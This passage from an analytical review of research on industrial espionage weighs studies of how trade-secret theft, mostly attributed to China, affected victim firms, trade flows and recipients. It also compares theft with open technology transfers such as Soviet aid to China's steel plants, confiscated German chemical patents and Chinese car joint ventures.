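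This appears to contradict the share-price evidence, in which research-intensive firms did worse, but the two studies measure different things. Searle and Vivian classify individual firms by their own research spending and look at a few days of trading, while Kao and Tadepalli classify whole industries and look at years of sales. Investors may also overrate secrets in exciting industries and underrate those in duller ones, such as paint formulas. Neither result is strong enough to support firm conclusions, and the share-price result is the weaker of the two.

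After a theft, revenue fell both in industries dominated by a few firms and in more competitive ones, but research spending fell only in the competitive ones. Dominant firms may earn enough to keep funding research when sales fall. If so, the concern that theft discourages innovation applies mainly to firms that earn less.

### Victims that carried on as before

Kao and Tadepalli found almost no sign that firms became more secretive after a theft, or that they stopped hiring people from the country that stole from them.

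- **Patents.** Victims were 20 to 30 percent less likely to file any patents 5 to 10 years after a theft, in line with their smaller size. They did not file fewer patents per dollar of research, as they would have if they had begun keeping more inventions secret. They were also no less likely to share a patent with an inventor living in China.
- **Hiring.** Victims kept hiring Chinese graduates with advanced technical degrees on student work permits at the same rate relative to revenue. The estimate is precise enough to rule out all but tiny changes.
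- **Markets.** Victims did not leave China or reduce the number of regions in which they did business.

One result points the other way, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.068): five years after a theft, the number of Asian scientists at victim firms was down by 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for other scientists. Employee reviews showed no sign that the firms had become less welcoming, so Kao and Tadepalli think it more likely that Asian scientists had better offers elsewhere. They acknowledge that reviews would probably not reveal a manager who quietly stopped making offers to Chinese applicants, but the data on graduates suggest that this was not common.

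Executives hardly mentioned the thefts either. Kao and Tadepalli used a language model to look for some 16,000 features in transcripts of calls with investors, and compared how these features changed at firms that had lost secrets and at firms where the theft had failed. The changes differed significantly for only two features, one concerning formatting and the other the word "while". The method covers only the first 16,000 characters of each transcript, so it may miss analysts' questions near the end. But Kao and Tadepalli also read some calls, and found that executives and analysts tended not to mention the theft, even after it was public.

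They find this puzzling and suggest several reasons. Executives may stay silent to avoid alarming shareholders, managers may play down failures in their own departments, and firms may be too confident of their lead. Victims may also have already known that spies were targeting them, in which case another theft gave them no reason to change anything. Or they may have tightened access to their files, a change outsiders can't see.

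A simpler explanation for the silence on these calls is that theft may have caused only part of the decline. Analysts question executives closely when sales miss a forecast by a few percent, so it is hard to believe that nobody would have asked about a theft that cost a company 40 percent of its revenue.

### Can investors have missed a 40 percent loss?

If a theft reduces a firm's revenue by 40 percent in equal steps over five years and its profit margins stay the same, the firm should end up worth roughly 40 percent less. Yet share prices hardly react to news of a theft.

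Late disclosure is part of the answer. The median gap between the start of a theft and its public announcement is 2.2 years, and the average is over three. After 2.2 years, revenue in this example has already fallen by about 18 percent, and investors have seen the fall in the accounts without knowing its cause. Revenue still has to fall from 82 to 60 percent of its original level, a further drop of 27 percent. Investors who understood what the theft meant should therefore still mark the shares down by about a quarter when it is announced, unless they had already foreseen the rest of the decline.

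Share prices fall by much less than a quarter in the days after an announcement. Kao and Tadepalli estimate a fall of roughly 4 percent in the first week, with a wide margin of error. Their estimate is larger than Searle and Vivian's average, perhaps because it covers only foreign thefts that succeeded.

Over longer periods, the same share price estimates do match the company accounts. Share values fell by 20 to 30 percent in the two years after a theft began, and by about 20 percent in the two years after it became public. If these falls are separate, they add up to 40 or 50 percent, close to the loss of revenue. On this reading, investors gradually notice that the company is doing worse but never fully connect the decline with the theft. After failed thefts, estimated returns were positive but very uncertain.

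Returns over two years are much less reliable than returns over a few days, because small errors in the expected return accumulate. Kao and Tadepalli appear to estimate each share's normal behaviour from only the 30 days before the theft began. If a share beat the market by 0.05 percent a day in that month, and the calculation treats this as normal, then average performance over the next 500 trading days will look like a loss of 25 percent. Thieves who pick firms whose shares have recently beaten the market would produce this pattern. The long-run falls are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem, and they might also reflect the same unrelated troubles as the accounts.

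A rough comparison with the value of the secrets gives more reason for doubt. The typical victim in Kao and Tadepalli's data had revenue of about 3 billion dollars a year before a successful theft, assuming their figures are in millions of dollars, as is usual for the American database they use. Losing 40 percent of that would mean losing 1.2 billion dollars in revenue a year, or about 95 million dollars in profit at the average net profit margin of 8 percent. By comparison, the typical secret in Searle and Vivian's criminal cases was worth 2.7 million dollars in total.

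The two samples differ, and court valuations are often crude. A valuation that covers only what the secret cost to develop may be far below the value of the lost sales. But to explain the gap, court valuations would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred when losses are added up over several years. Most large firms also sell many products, so the theft of one formula is unlikely to put 40 percent of their sales at risk. It seems more likely that the thefts did real harm in some cases and that a good part of the average decline has other causes.

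### Declining leaders and detected thefts

One possible explanation for the victims' decline is that many were industry leaders, which have more room to fall than to rise. In over half of the cases, the victim was among the three largest listed firms in its industry. Comparing such firms with ordinary ones could make this decline look like an effect of theft.

Kao and Tadepalli checked what happens to revenue after a firm first becomes a leader, and found no systematic decline. But victims that led their industries had done so for nearly four years on average before the theft, and often for much longer, so the check mostly covers the wrong period. A more convincing test would compare them with leaders of similar age and size in industries without thefts. Failed thefts offer some comparison, since their targets were also large companies, but there are few of them.

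A company's revenue also falls when it sells a division. General Electric and DuPont, the most frequent victims in Searle and Vivian's data, both sold or spun off large businesses during these decades for reasons that had little to do with espionage. Such reorganizations would also reduce assets and staff without necessarily changing margins, which is the pattern in the accounts. Large conglomerates probably reorganize more often than the smaller firms the study compares them with.

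The way thefts come to light may distort the results even more. A firm has good reason to look for a thief if it finds a copy of its product on the market or loses a major customer to an unknown rival, but it may never look if its sales hold up. Successful thefts would therefore tend to enter the data when the victim is already losing business. Failed thefts come to light when someone catches the thief, which can happen as easily at a thriving firm as at a struggling one. In the data, revenue would then fall after successful thefts but not after failed ones, even if the average successful theft did little harm. The placebo test can't detect this bias, and nobody knows how large it is because nobody has recorded how each theft came to light and compared the results.

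Some thefts surface by chance. Glennon and colleagues describe the case of two engineers at the chip maker NetLogic who set up their own company and sought money from a Chinese government fund. One engineer's wife alerted NetLogic's chief executive and the FBI in 2002. NetLogic fired the two men in 2003, prosecutors charged them in 2007, and a trial in 2009 ended in acquittal. The choice of date also matters in such a case, because the alleged theft, the tip-off and the public charges lie years apart and a study could reasonably use any of them.

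The known cases also depend on prosecutors, who are more likely to take on a case if the secret was valuable and the evidence is good, and on firms, which may not report a theft because they fear embarrassment or a quarrel with the Chinese government. Kao and Tadepalli argue that the total damage must be greater than they estimate because there are cases they can't see. That is true if the hidden thefts did any harm, but counting them would lower the average damage if most were minor.

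Other gaps could make the estimates too small. A firm that goes bankrupt after a theft stops publishing accounts and drops out of the comparison. At least 34 of the 142 identified victims never had listed shares, and a small company with one product may suffer more from a theft than General Electric would. When Glennon and colleagues matched their own 243 cases to listed American firms that held patents, only 62 firms remained. The results in this field therefore describe large, established companies.

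### Hackers and insiders

Kao and Tadepalli recorded whether each of the 164 incidents was mainly a cyber intrusion. They mark the cyber intrusions in colour on a timeline, but don't give a total or estimate their effects separately. They describe an employee who downloads files in return for money and a job in China as representative of many cases.

Searle and Vivian come closer to a separate estimate. In 34 of their 103 thefts, the thief needed more than basic computer skills, for example to get around security systems or to hack in from outside. Over 11 days, the abnormal return in these cases was −0.31 percent with one model of expected returns and +0.66 percent with another, and neither differed significantly from the return in the other thefts. This group includes employees as well as hackers. The 22 thefts by outsiders had a more negative return, as the table above shows, but outsiders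 need not be hackers. The sample comes from criminal cases, which require a defendant whom prosecutors can name, so it probably includes few remote break-ins by foreign intelligence services.

Studies of cyber incidents in general also find small reactions. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents between 2012 and 2022 and found no significant abnormal returns across the market. It adjusts for the higher volatility of share prices around such news and for their tendency to move together, both of which make ordinary tests overstate statistical significance. But a general sample of cyber incidents is a poor guide to espionage, because it includes incidents such as password leaks and website outages, which do not help a competitor build anything.

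A separate estimate for intrusions would be useful, because a hacker delivers only files, while an insider who moves to Shanghai with a hard drive can also explain what is on it, correct mistakes in the documents and train new colleagues. If tacit knowledge matters as much for these firms as it did for East German chip makers, the average loss after an intrusion with no insider should be smaller than the pooled figure.

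## What China gained from theft

The 40 percent fall in victims' revenue would not measure what China gained, even if theft caused all of it. To measure the gain, researchers would have to track whoever received the stolen information, and in most cases nobody knows who that was.

Kao and Tadepalli could identify a listed suspect company in 27 incidents, but they consider their data too noisy to estimate what happened to the suspects. Those incidents would also make a poor sample, because listed companies tend to be large and have many other reasons to grow. The case collections of Glennon and colleagues and of Searle and Vivian also follow the victims, so none of the three studies links thefts to the output, patents or productivity of Chinese firms.

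### Exports as a substitute

Kao and Tadepalli therefore look for China's gain in trade statistics, which include exports by unlisted companies. In a standard trade model, a country exports more of a product when it becomes better at making that product relative to other countries. If stolen technology made Chinese factories more productive, China's exports of the products they make with it should rise.

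The study converts each victim's main industry into the six-digit product codes used in trade statistics. All codes belonging to an industry count as targeted from the year of the first theft in that industry. The comparison group consists of nearby codes, which share their first four digits with a targeted code but have no known theft. Only the 129 incidents with China as the suspected beneficiary count. In simplified notation, the equation is

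y(i, s, t) = γ(k) + β(k) × US(i) + δ(k) × China(i) + α(i, s) + λ(i, t) + ε(i, s, t)

where i is the exporting country, s the product, t the year and k the number of years since the first theft.

- y is the logarithm of exports.
- γ(k) is the change in exports of targeted products by countries other than the United States and China.
- β(k) and δ(k) measure how far American and Chinese exports depart from that change. Like γ(k), they apply only to targeted products.
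- α(i, s) is a constant for each country and product, which absorbs permanent strengths.
- λ(i, t) is a constant for each country and year. It absorbs the general boom in Chinese exports, for example.
- ε is everything else.

| Exporter | After successful thefts | After failed thefts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 40% lower after ten years | No decline |
| China | Lower at first, then a recovery | Higher |
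| World | About 10% lower | No decline outside China |

Kao and Tadepalli conclude that the thefts caused a net loss and that China did not gain enough in export markets to offset the American losses.

The American figure is surprisingly large. Every product of the semiconductor industry counts as targeted if spies steal a single chip design. If the victim accounts for half of an industry's exports and loses 40 percent of them while its rivals' exports stay the same, the industry's exports fall by only 20 percent. Kao and Tadepalli found no meaningful effect on other firms in the victim's industry, so rivals do seem to be unaffected. They suggest that victims may lose more in the affected products than in the rest of their business, that a few giant firms dominate most industries, and that spies hit many industries repeatedly, which could explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation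 is that spies chose industries in which American production was already moving abroad.

The margins of error are also likely too narrow. The calculation allows for correlation over time within each country-product pair, but not across products. One theft counts as affecting many products at once, and other events in the industry can affect all of them too.

In their December 2025 draft, Kao and Tadepalli had put the fall in American exports at 60 percent. They don't explain the change in either version. It may come from how they count the years after a theft. The yearly indicators overlap as defined in the December text, while the March 2026 text assigns each year to exactly one indicator. If they changed the calculation along with the wording, the estimates would change too. But the same definition applies to victims' revenue, and that estimate changed much less. A headline result that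 drops by a third in eleven weeks is too unstable to use as a precise figure.

### Where a Chinese gain could hide

The lack of a visible rise in Chinese exports is weak evidence that China gained nothing. One reason, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, is that Chinese firms may use stolen technology to replace imports, which would raise their sales at home rather than abroad.

Suppose China imports 10 billion dollars' worth of industrial valves a year and exports 1 billion dollars' worth. If a stolen design lets Chinese factories replace 4 billion dollars of the imports, the Chinese valve industry gains a great deal, but its exports stay at 1 billion while other countries' exports fall by 4 billion. The trade statistics would show losses for the United States, a smaller world market and no gain for China, which is roughly what Kao and Tadepalli found. Part of the 10 percent fall in world exports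 could therefore be trade that Chinese production replaced, and that part would not be a net loss to the world.

The victims' accounts partly support this explanation. Five years after a theft, their exports to China had fallen by about 60 percent. But their sales within the United States had fallen just as much, and Chinese firms that supply only China cannot have taken those customers. If Chinese exporters had taken them, Chinese exports should have risen. Breaking down American exports by destination would help test the explanation, because import replacement should reduce exports to China much more than exports to Europe.

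The failed thefts make the Chinese result even harder to interpret. Chinese exports rose in industries where spies had tried and failed, so something other than stolen technology must have been raising them. In December, Kao and Tadepalli thought this might mean they had overstated the effects on China. In March they drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if Chinese exports would have risen anyway, flat exports after a successful theft mean that the theft held them back.

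Taken literally, this implies that Chinese industry would have exported more if its spies had failed. That is possible if factories gave up their own workable designs for stolen ones they couldn't master, but it seems more likely that the two groups of industries differed in other ways. Only 26 of the 129 thefts failed, and 33.6 percent of the product codes in the failed group also appear in the successful group. The test therefore can't establish how Chinese exports would have developed without the thefts.

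The choice of comparison products could also hide a gain. If engineers apply a stolen process to the closely related goods used for comparison, exports of both those goods and the targeted products rise, and the difference between them stays at zero.

Some of the gain may also be military, and a military gain such as a better radar for the Chinese air force would not show up in exports. Of the industries targeted, 88 percent make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 percent of industries in general.

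### From stolen data to a working product

*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a 2025 ITIF report, describes Chinese espionage as an elaborate system of cyber intrusions, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. The scale of the effort suggests the Chinese government expects to benefit, but East Germany also kept expanding its program while much of what it collected was of little use.

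Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divide the path from theft to benefit into three steps. A state has to acquire the data, government bodies and companies have to absorb it, and then someone has to use it to compete successfully. If half of the attempts that reach each step succeed, only one in eight leads to a competitive product.

Lindsay and Cheung call Chinese hacking impressive but doubt that it gives China a meaningful strategic advantage, because inefficiency at the later steps can erode the value of what the hackers steal. They also warn that relying too much on espionage could hold back China's attempt to become a leading industrial power, and the East German patent figures give that warning some support. But Lindsay and Cheung do not estimate how much of the value China loses, and a country that steals very large amounts of data can waste most of it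 and still gain overall.

### Why stealth fighters are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a weapon is cheaper and faster than inventing one only under two conditions. The copier must be able to acquire the necessary factories, laboratories and skills fairly easily, and the inventor's know-how must spread before the weapon is obsolete.

Both conditions held before the First World War. When Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. It still caught up within three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical companies could apply their civilian skills to armour and shells.

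Modern weapons are far more complex than earlier ones. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the American F-22 stealth fighter runs on 1.7 million lines of software. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Civilian factories rarely work that precisely, so a country can't simply convert them to make modern weapons.

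Much of the know-how is also tacit and spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, so a single defector could explain only a fraction of it. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left.

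China is a hard test of the argument because it had so much help. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it received technology legally from Russia, Israel and Western companies. Between 2010 and 2015, it spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine. Yet its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with underpowered engines, flight-control software problems and small forward wings that made it easier to detect.

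The J-20's shortcomings are good evidence that stolen designs were not enough to match the F-22, but weaker evidence that the designs saved China little.

Gilli and Gilli note that both aircraft took about twenty years to develop, and conclude that China saved little time. But by their own account, China's experience in the late 1990s was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Without foreign technology, China may have been unable to progress from those designs to a stealth fighter, even a flawed one, in the time the United States took to develop the F-22. It is unknown how much of China's foreign help came from theft.

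Their cost comparison is also doubtful. They cite a price of 100 to 120 million dollars for a J-20 and 143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 percent. More importantly, stolen designs mainly save development costs, while these are prices per aircraft, which also depend on wages and on how many aircraft a country builds.

The dates also make the J-20 a weak test of what hacking contributed. China was already testing the aircraft in 2010, so the data stolen in 2011 came too late to shape the basic design, and the data stolen in 2009 probably did too. Gilli and Gilli stress that early design choices largely determine how well a weapon performs. An aircraft designed after the intrusions would be a better test.

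One of their historical examples also shows that a country can lack the equipment to use what it steals, but can then buy that equipment. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Toshiba later sold Moscow machines for this purpose.

### Replies and newer aircraft

The political scientist Robert Farley welcomed the article in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), but later objected that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because minor defects can reveal an aircraft. They added that China was trying to beat the United States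 using the American approach, rather than choosing a cheaper strategy suited to a weaker air force.

This answers whether China could match American fighters, but not Farley's point as it applies to the return on espionage. A country that uses theft to move from far behind to second place has gained something, even if it would still lose to the leader.

Other political scientists objected that a country can copy a weapon if it wants to badly enough. In Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), an interview, Mauro Gilli answered that some skills take years of practice no matter how much a government spends. He pointed to Chinese engines that exploded in ground tests for reasons the engineers could not find. But he also said that having foreign designs is much better than not having them. *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), by Horowitz,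 Pasandideh and colleagues, continued the debate in the journal that had published the article. Gilli and Gilli had criticized Horowitz, among others, for assuming that military hardware is easy to copy.

China has since built many more stealth fighters. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion piece that doubts their stealth, puts the number of J-20s at perhaps 300. China also unveiled a second type, the J-35A. David Allvin, the US Air Force's chief of staff, says in EurAsian Times' *"Clear Copy" Of F-35!* that comparing it side by side with the F-35 shows where China probably got the blueprints.

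If Allvin is right, theft helped China choose a shape that American engineers had spent years refining. But anyone can photograph the outside of an aircraft, and a similar shape reveals little about the engines, coatings, sensors or software, which Gilli and Gilli consider the hardest parts.

There may also be losses at the last of Lindsay and Cheung's three steps. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis that found China attributes American success with stealth mainly to advanced technology. According to the analysis, the main reason is that American forces use stealth as one component of integrated air warfare. This is a rival's assessment, but knowing how to use stealth this way is a plausible example of knowledge that blueprints do not contain.

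### Wind turbines and memory chips

For civilian products, sales are a simpler test of whether stolen technology was useful. Sinovel, a Chinese company, paid an employee of its American supplier AMSC for turbine software and put the copied software into turbines it sold, including some in Massachusetts. Sinovel already had most of what it needed to use the code, because it was China's largest turbine maker and had been installing AMSC's equipment for years. It also had expert help, since the employee adapted the software for it.

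The theft worked technically, but it did not make Sinovel a lasting success. The company was the world's second-largest turbine maker in 2010, the year before the theft. It then lost most of its market share and made heavy losses, and in 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it. The Chinese market had slowed, Sinovel's turbines had quality problems, and regulators penalized it for overstating its 2011 revenue. The stolen code may still have been valuable, because without it Sinovel might have declined even faster or had to keep buying from AMSC.

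An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. That was less than the $100 million it had owed for earlier shipments, so Sinovel may have gained financially overall. But most of that gain would have come from not paying its bills, which it could have done without the theft.

In the memory-chip case, the recipient had little chance to use the technology. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was building a plant costing more than $5 billion to make DRAM, the working memory in computers. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC was developing the plant's manufacturing process and had hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory maker. American prosecutors alleged that some of these engineers brought with them Micron secrets worth up to $8.75 billion.

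In October 2018, the US government restricted sales of American equipment and parts to Jinhua. Foreign engineers left the plant, UMC suspended its work, and Jinhua missed its target for mass production. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 because prosecutors had not proved their case.

Micron's files were worth very little to Jinhua while it could not get the machines needed to use them. The case can't show whether Jinhua's engineers would have mastered the process with a fully equipped plant.

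Another Chinese DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), did become a large producer. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing manufacturing secrets to it, but CXMT also drew on technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German chip maker, and spent heavily on its own research. If the charges are true, CXMT may be a much better example of profitable theft than Sinovel or Jinhua, though its sales alone are not enough to measure how much the stolen secrets contributed.

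## Technology transfers made in the open

Legal and compulsory transfers of technology are much easier to study than theft. Records show what changed hands and who received it, and researchers can follow the recipients for decades. In some cases an accident or a war decided who received what, which is close to an experiment. Researchers can use these cases to separate the effects of documents and samples, which spies usually deliver, from the effects of teachers, whom they usually can't. They can't use them to measure the return to espionage itself.

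### Soviet machines with and without teachers

The clearest comparison is the Soviet Union's help in building whole industrial complexes in China in the 1950s. The programme was known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139, and it cost the equivalent of about 46 percent of China's 1949 GDP. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed the programme's 304 steel plants, each meant to copy a particular Soviet plant.

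Every plant was supposed to receive Soviet machines with blueprints, and Soviet experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and production planning, showed technicians how to run the machines, and trained supervisors in quality control. The machines and the experts arrived late. In July 1960, as relations between the two governments broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

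Luck played a large part in this. The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to be copies of one in Volgograd, but a fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet training team set out late, partly because its translators were slow to learn Chinese. The team trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who visited in the early 1960s, found a modern complex at Baotou making high-quality steel. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and producing enormous amounts of scrap.

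Giorcelli and Li compare how the three groups' output changed from the year before each plant received its Soviet aid, or should have received it:

| Years after the transfer | Machines only, compared with no Soviet aid | Machines and training, compared with machines only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No significant difference | +7.9% |
| 7 | +12.0% | – |
| 20 | No longer significant | +19.1% |
| 40 | No significant difference | +48.7% |

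Productivity followed the same pattern. After 40 years, the trained plants were 46 percent more productive than those with only machines, and they did not use significantly more workers, coke or iron.

The machines thus gave a temporary boost, while the training raised growth. The figures imply that from the second to the twentieth year, output at the trained plants grew about 0.5 percent a year faster than at plants with only machines, and about 1.1 percent a year faster over the next twenty years. This growth advantage increased around 1978, when China opened to foreign trade. After that, the trained plants exported 34 percent more steel to the West than the others.

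Some of the early benefit came from simple routines, such as Soviet methods that cut the time needed to check the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. Later, the trained plants replaced the Soviet technology, which was obsolete by the late 1960s. They were more likely to adopt two newer methods, the basic oxygen process and continuous casting, when China could get little help from abroad. Plants that had received only machines adopted them no more often than plants with no Soviet aid. Both methods already existed elsewhere, so the trained plants were not inventing them, but they were doing more technical work of their own. Their Soviet training had encouraged them to set up research laboratories.

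The main doubt is whether luck decided which plants received training. The large complexes at Anshan, Wuhan and Baotou all received it, and the two governments may have cared most about those. The three groups of plants did have similar output, workforces and planned delivery dates beforehand, and the result holds when plants in Manchuria, including those at Anshan, are excluded. But the 304 plants belonged to only 20 complexes. With so few complexes, as with the 16 East German industries, tests can easily miss a real difference.

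Besides teaching, the experts brought technical data and product designs, helped direct construction, and took the relevant materials with them when they left. Some of the benefit that Giorcelli and Li attribute to know-how may therefore have come from documents that only the experts had. Because no plant received training without machines, the study can't show the effect of training alone.

These results probably exaggerate how much a more advanced country loses by having no teachers. In 1957, fewer than 35 percent of the engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. East Germany had a long industrial tradition, and its engineers could work out much more for themselves.

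Giorcelli and Li estimate that the programme's benefits between 1952 and 1978 were about 2.65 times its costs. This is not directly comparable with the much higher return claimed for the Stasi, 500 to 1, because Giorcelli and Li include the cost of building the factories and the farm output that China gave up, whereas the Stasi ratio counts only an intelligence budget.

### German patents in American hands

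A compulsory licence lets a firm use a patent without the owner's consent. In November 1918, the US Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents, and most of those in chemistry were German. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms at low prices. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, count 727 licensed chemical patents and 326 firms that took licences.

The licences gave the firms the right to make the products, and so a reason to learn how. They came without machines or teachers, and they provided no new documents, because anyone can read a patent.

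Moser and Voena divided 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry, and compared the 336 fields that received at least one licence with the rest. After 1918, American inventors obtained an average of 0.151 more patents a year in each licensed field than otherwise expected. The average field had 0.619 a year, so this is a 24 percent increase, which they round down to about 20 percent in their conclusions.

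The increase became statistically significant only in 1927 and was largest from 1931. Since patents took two to three years to grant, the main rise in applications began six to nine years after most of the licences were issued.

Several cases that Moser and Voena collected from historians help to explain the delay:

- **Missing details.** The German company BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, with exact temperatures and pressures but few particulars about the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it.
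- **Missing skill.** In a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.
- **Missing staff.** The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the German firm Bayer's production machinery as well as its patents, but couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

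The chemical company Du Pont is the case closest to espionage. A British firm that had bought a confiscated German dye plant agreed to share its indigo-making secrets with Du Pont. Even with this inside information and the patents, Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green.

The size of the increase in patenting is less certain than its direction. The Patent Office lists many inventions under several fields, so one invention can count more than once. When Moser and Voena use only each patent's main field, the increase is 8 percent and no longer statistically significant, although the effect of each additional licence still is. Their list of licences may also be incomplete. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, a research brief on how licensing affected the German inventors, counts 1,246 licensed patents. If some of the extra patents belong to fields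 that Moser and Voena treat as unlicensed, their comparison understates the effect.

American firms also chose which patents to license, mostly in fields where Americans had been weak and German companies had dominated. The war and the later tariffs on chemicals may therefore have helped American inventors in those fields even without licences. The wartime absence of German competitors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. German inventors received 103 American patents in the licensed fields in 1911 and two in 1919, but they were back to 103 by 1930, when the American increase was reaching its full size. French inventors, who couldn't take licences, showed no increase in the same fields. The tariffs are harder to rule out, because they stayed in place throughout and protected only American producers.

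Du Pont's patenting rose about four times as much for each licence it held as for each licence held by another firm. That suggests firms learned mostly by making the products themselves. But Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it had already planned, and Moser and Voena present this result as descriptive.

### Why patenting rose in America and fell in East Germany

East German industries that received more stolen material applied for fewer patents, while American chemists who worked from confiscated patents eventually obtained more. Neither group had anyone to teach them the technology, so that can't explain the difference.

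Timing may be the most important explanation. Glitz and Meyersson look at patent applications over the three years after a delivery. Moser and Voena would have found no clear increase over a period that short, because American firms were still learning to make the German products. Some East German research may also have recovered later, but East Germany ended too soon to observe the long-term effects of the heavy deliveries of the late 1980s. Researchers could test this for deliveries in the early 1970s, using the dataset of East German patents that Hipp and colleagues published.

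The supply of foreign technology also differed. The Americans received a single batch of patents and had to invent anything newer themselves, while the Stasi kept delivering new Western technology. An East German factory manager who could order next year's Western design had less reason to pay for a research team, so a steady supply may discourage research more than a single windfall does.

Competition had the same effect. German chemical companies had returned to the American market by 1921, and a firm that could make only their old dyes would have struggled to compete. East German factories faced less of this pressure because they sold mainly to customers who had little choice.

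Finally, part of the East German fall may reflect less patenting rather than less research, though this is speculation. A patent application describes how an invention works, so engineers who had improved a stolen process had good reason not to file one, whereas an American licensee could patent an improvement freely.

This evidence suggests that copying foreign technology need not reduce a country's own research, and that the East German result may be a poor guide to the effects of theft by a country whose firms face strong competition. It doesn't show that theft would have encouraged East German research under better conditions.

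### Car makers with foreign partners

In China's car industry, recipients worked alongside the owners of the technology for years. Until 2022, a foreign company making cars in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese one and could own at most half of it. The foreign company contributed know-how and existing models, and the Chinese partner provided factories and workers. The partner could also make cars under its own brand. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the partnership made those cars better.

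In a 2024 manuscript of the study, Bai and colleagues looked for particular strengths that the Chinese cars shared with the foreign ones. Simply comparing Chinese firms with and without foreign partners would be misleading, because the firms with partners were all state-owned and may have differed from the others in other ways. BMW's joint venture makes cars with strong engines, while one of Toyota's makes cars that use little fuel. If BMW's partner, Brilliance, has learned from BMW, its own cars should have better engines than their overall quality would suggest.

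They tested this with owner surveys from 2001 to 2014, which cover nearly all models made in China and measure 19 aspects of quality, such as engine faults and satisfaction with the seats. From each car's scores, they subtracted its overall quality and the typical score for its class, which left its relative strengths and weaknesses. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect, its Chinese partner's own cars of the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on that aspect than other Chinese firms' cars.

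The partnerships account for an estimated 8.3 percent of the improvement in the partners' own cars. Buyers of these cars reported 485 defects per 100 vehicles in 2001 to 2003 and 123 in 2014. The partnerships would therefore account for about 30 of the 362 fewer defects. Cars from Chinese firms without a foreign partner also improved, from 348 defects to 133.

Foreign technology probably contributed more than this estimate. If a firm learned something from its foreign partner that improved every part of a car equally, such as better discipline on the assembly line, the method would subtract that gain along with the car's overall quality. The comparison also leaves out anything firms without foreign partners learned, for example by hiring a joint venture's engineers.

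Most of the knowledge seems to have passed through people and suppliers. In a 2023 draft, Bai and colleagues estimated that workers who moved from the joint ventures to the Chinese partners could explain up to 54 percent of the benefit, and shared parts suppliers up to 65 percent. These shares must overlap, since they total more than 100 percent, and both are based on correlations. The benefit was greater when more of the workers who moved were engineers and designers. Patents hardly mattered, since only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the industry came from a joint venture. O'Reagan, a historian who has written about the Allies' use of German science after 1945, also treats exchanges of scientists and students as a way to share technical know-how.

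The study doesn't measure whether the partnerships encouraged the Chinese firms' own research, and the history is mixed. Volkswagen's partner in Shanghai formed its joint venture in 1984 but didn't launch its own brand, Roewe, until 2006, after the government had begun to promote domestic brands. Easy access to Volkswagen's models may have made the company complacent. But the early joint ventures mostly assembled imported kits, from which they could learn little, and China had made hardly any passenger cars before.

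Even close cooperation doesn't guarantee learning. General Motors and Toyota ran a joint factory in the United States from 1984 to 2010. General Motors tried to introduce Toyota's production methods at its other American plants but largely failed, according to the same 2023 draft, despite decades of experience making cars.

### How theft differs

A government that steals a design usually receives less than any of these recipients did. The steel plants without teachers had complete machines and still lost their advantage within 20 years. A thief with only drawings must also build or buy the machines. An insider who brings the files in person helps, but one engineer helps much less than a team that stays for three years.

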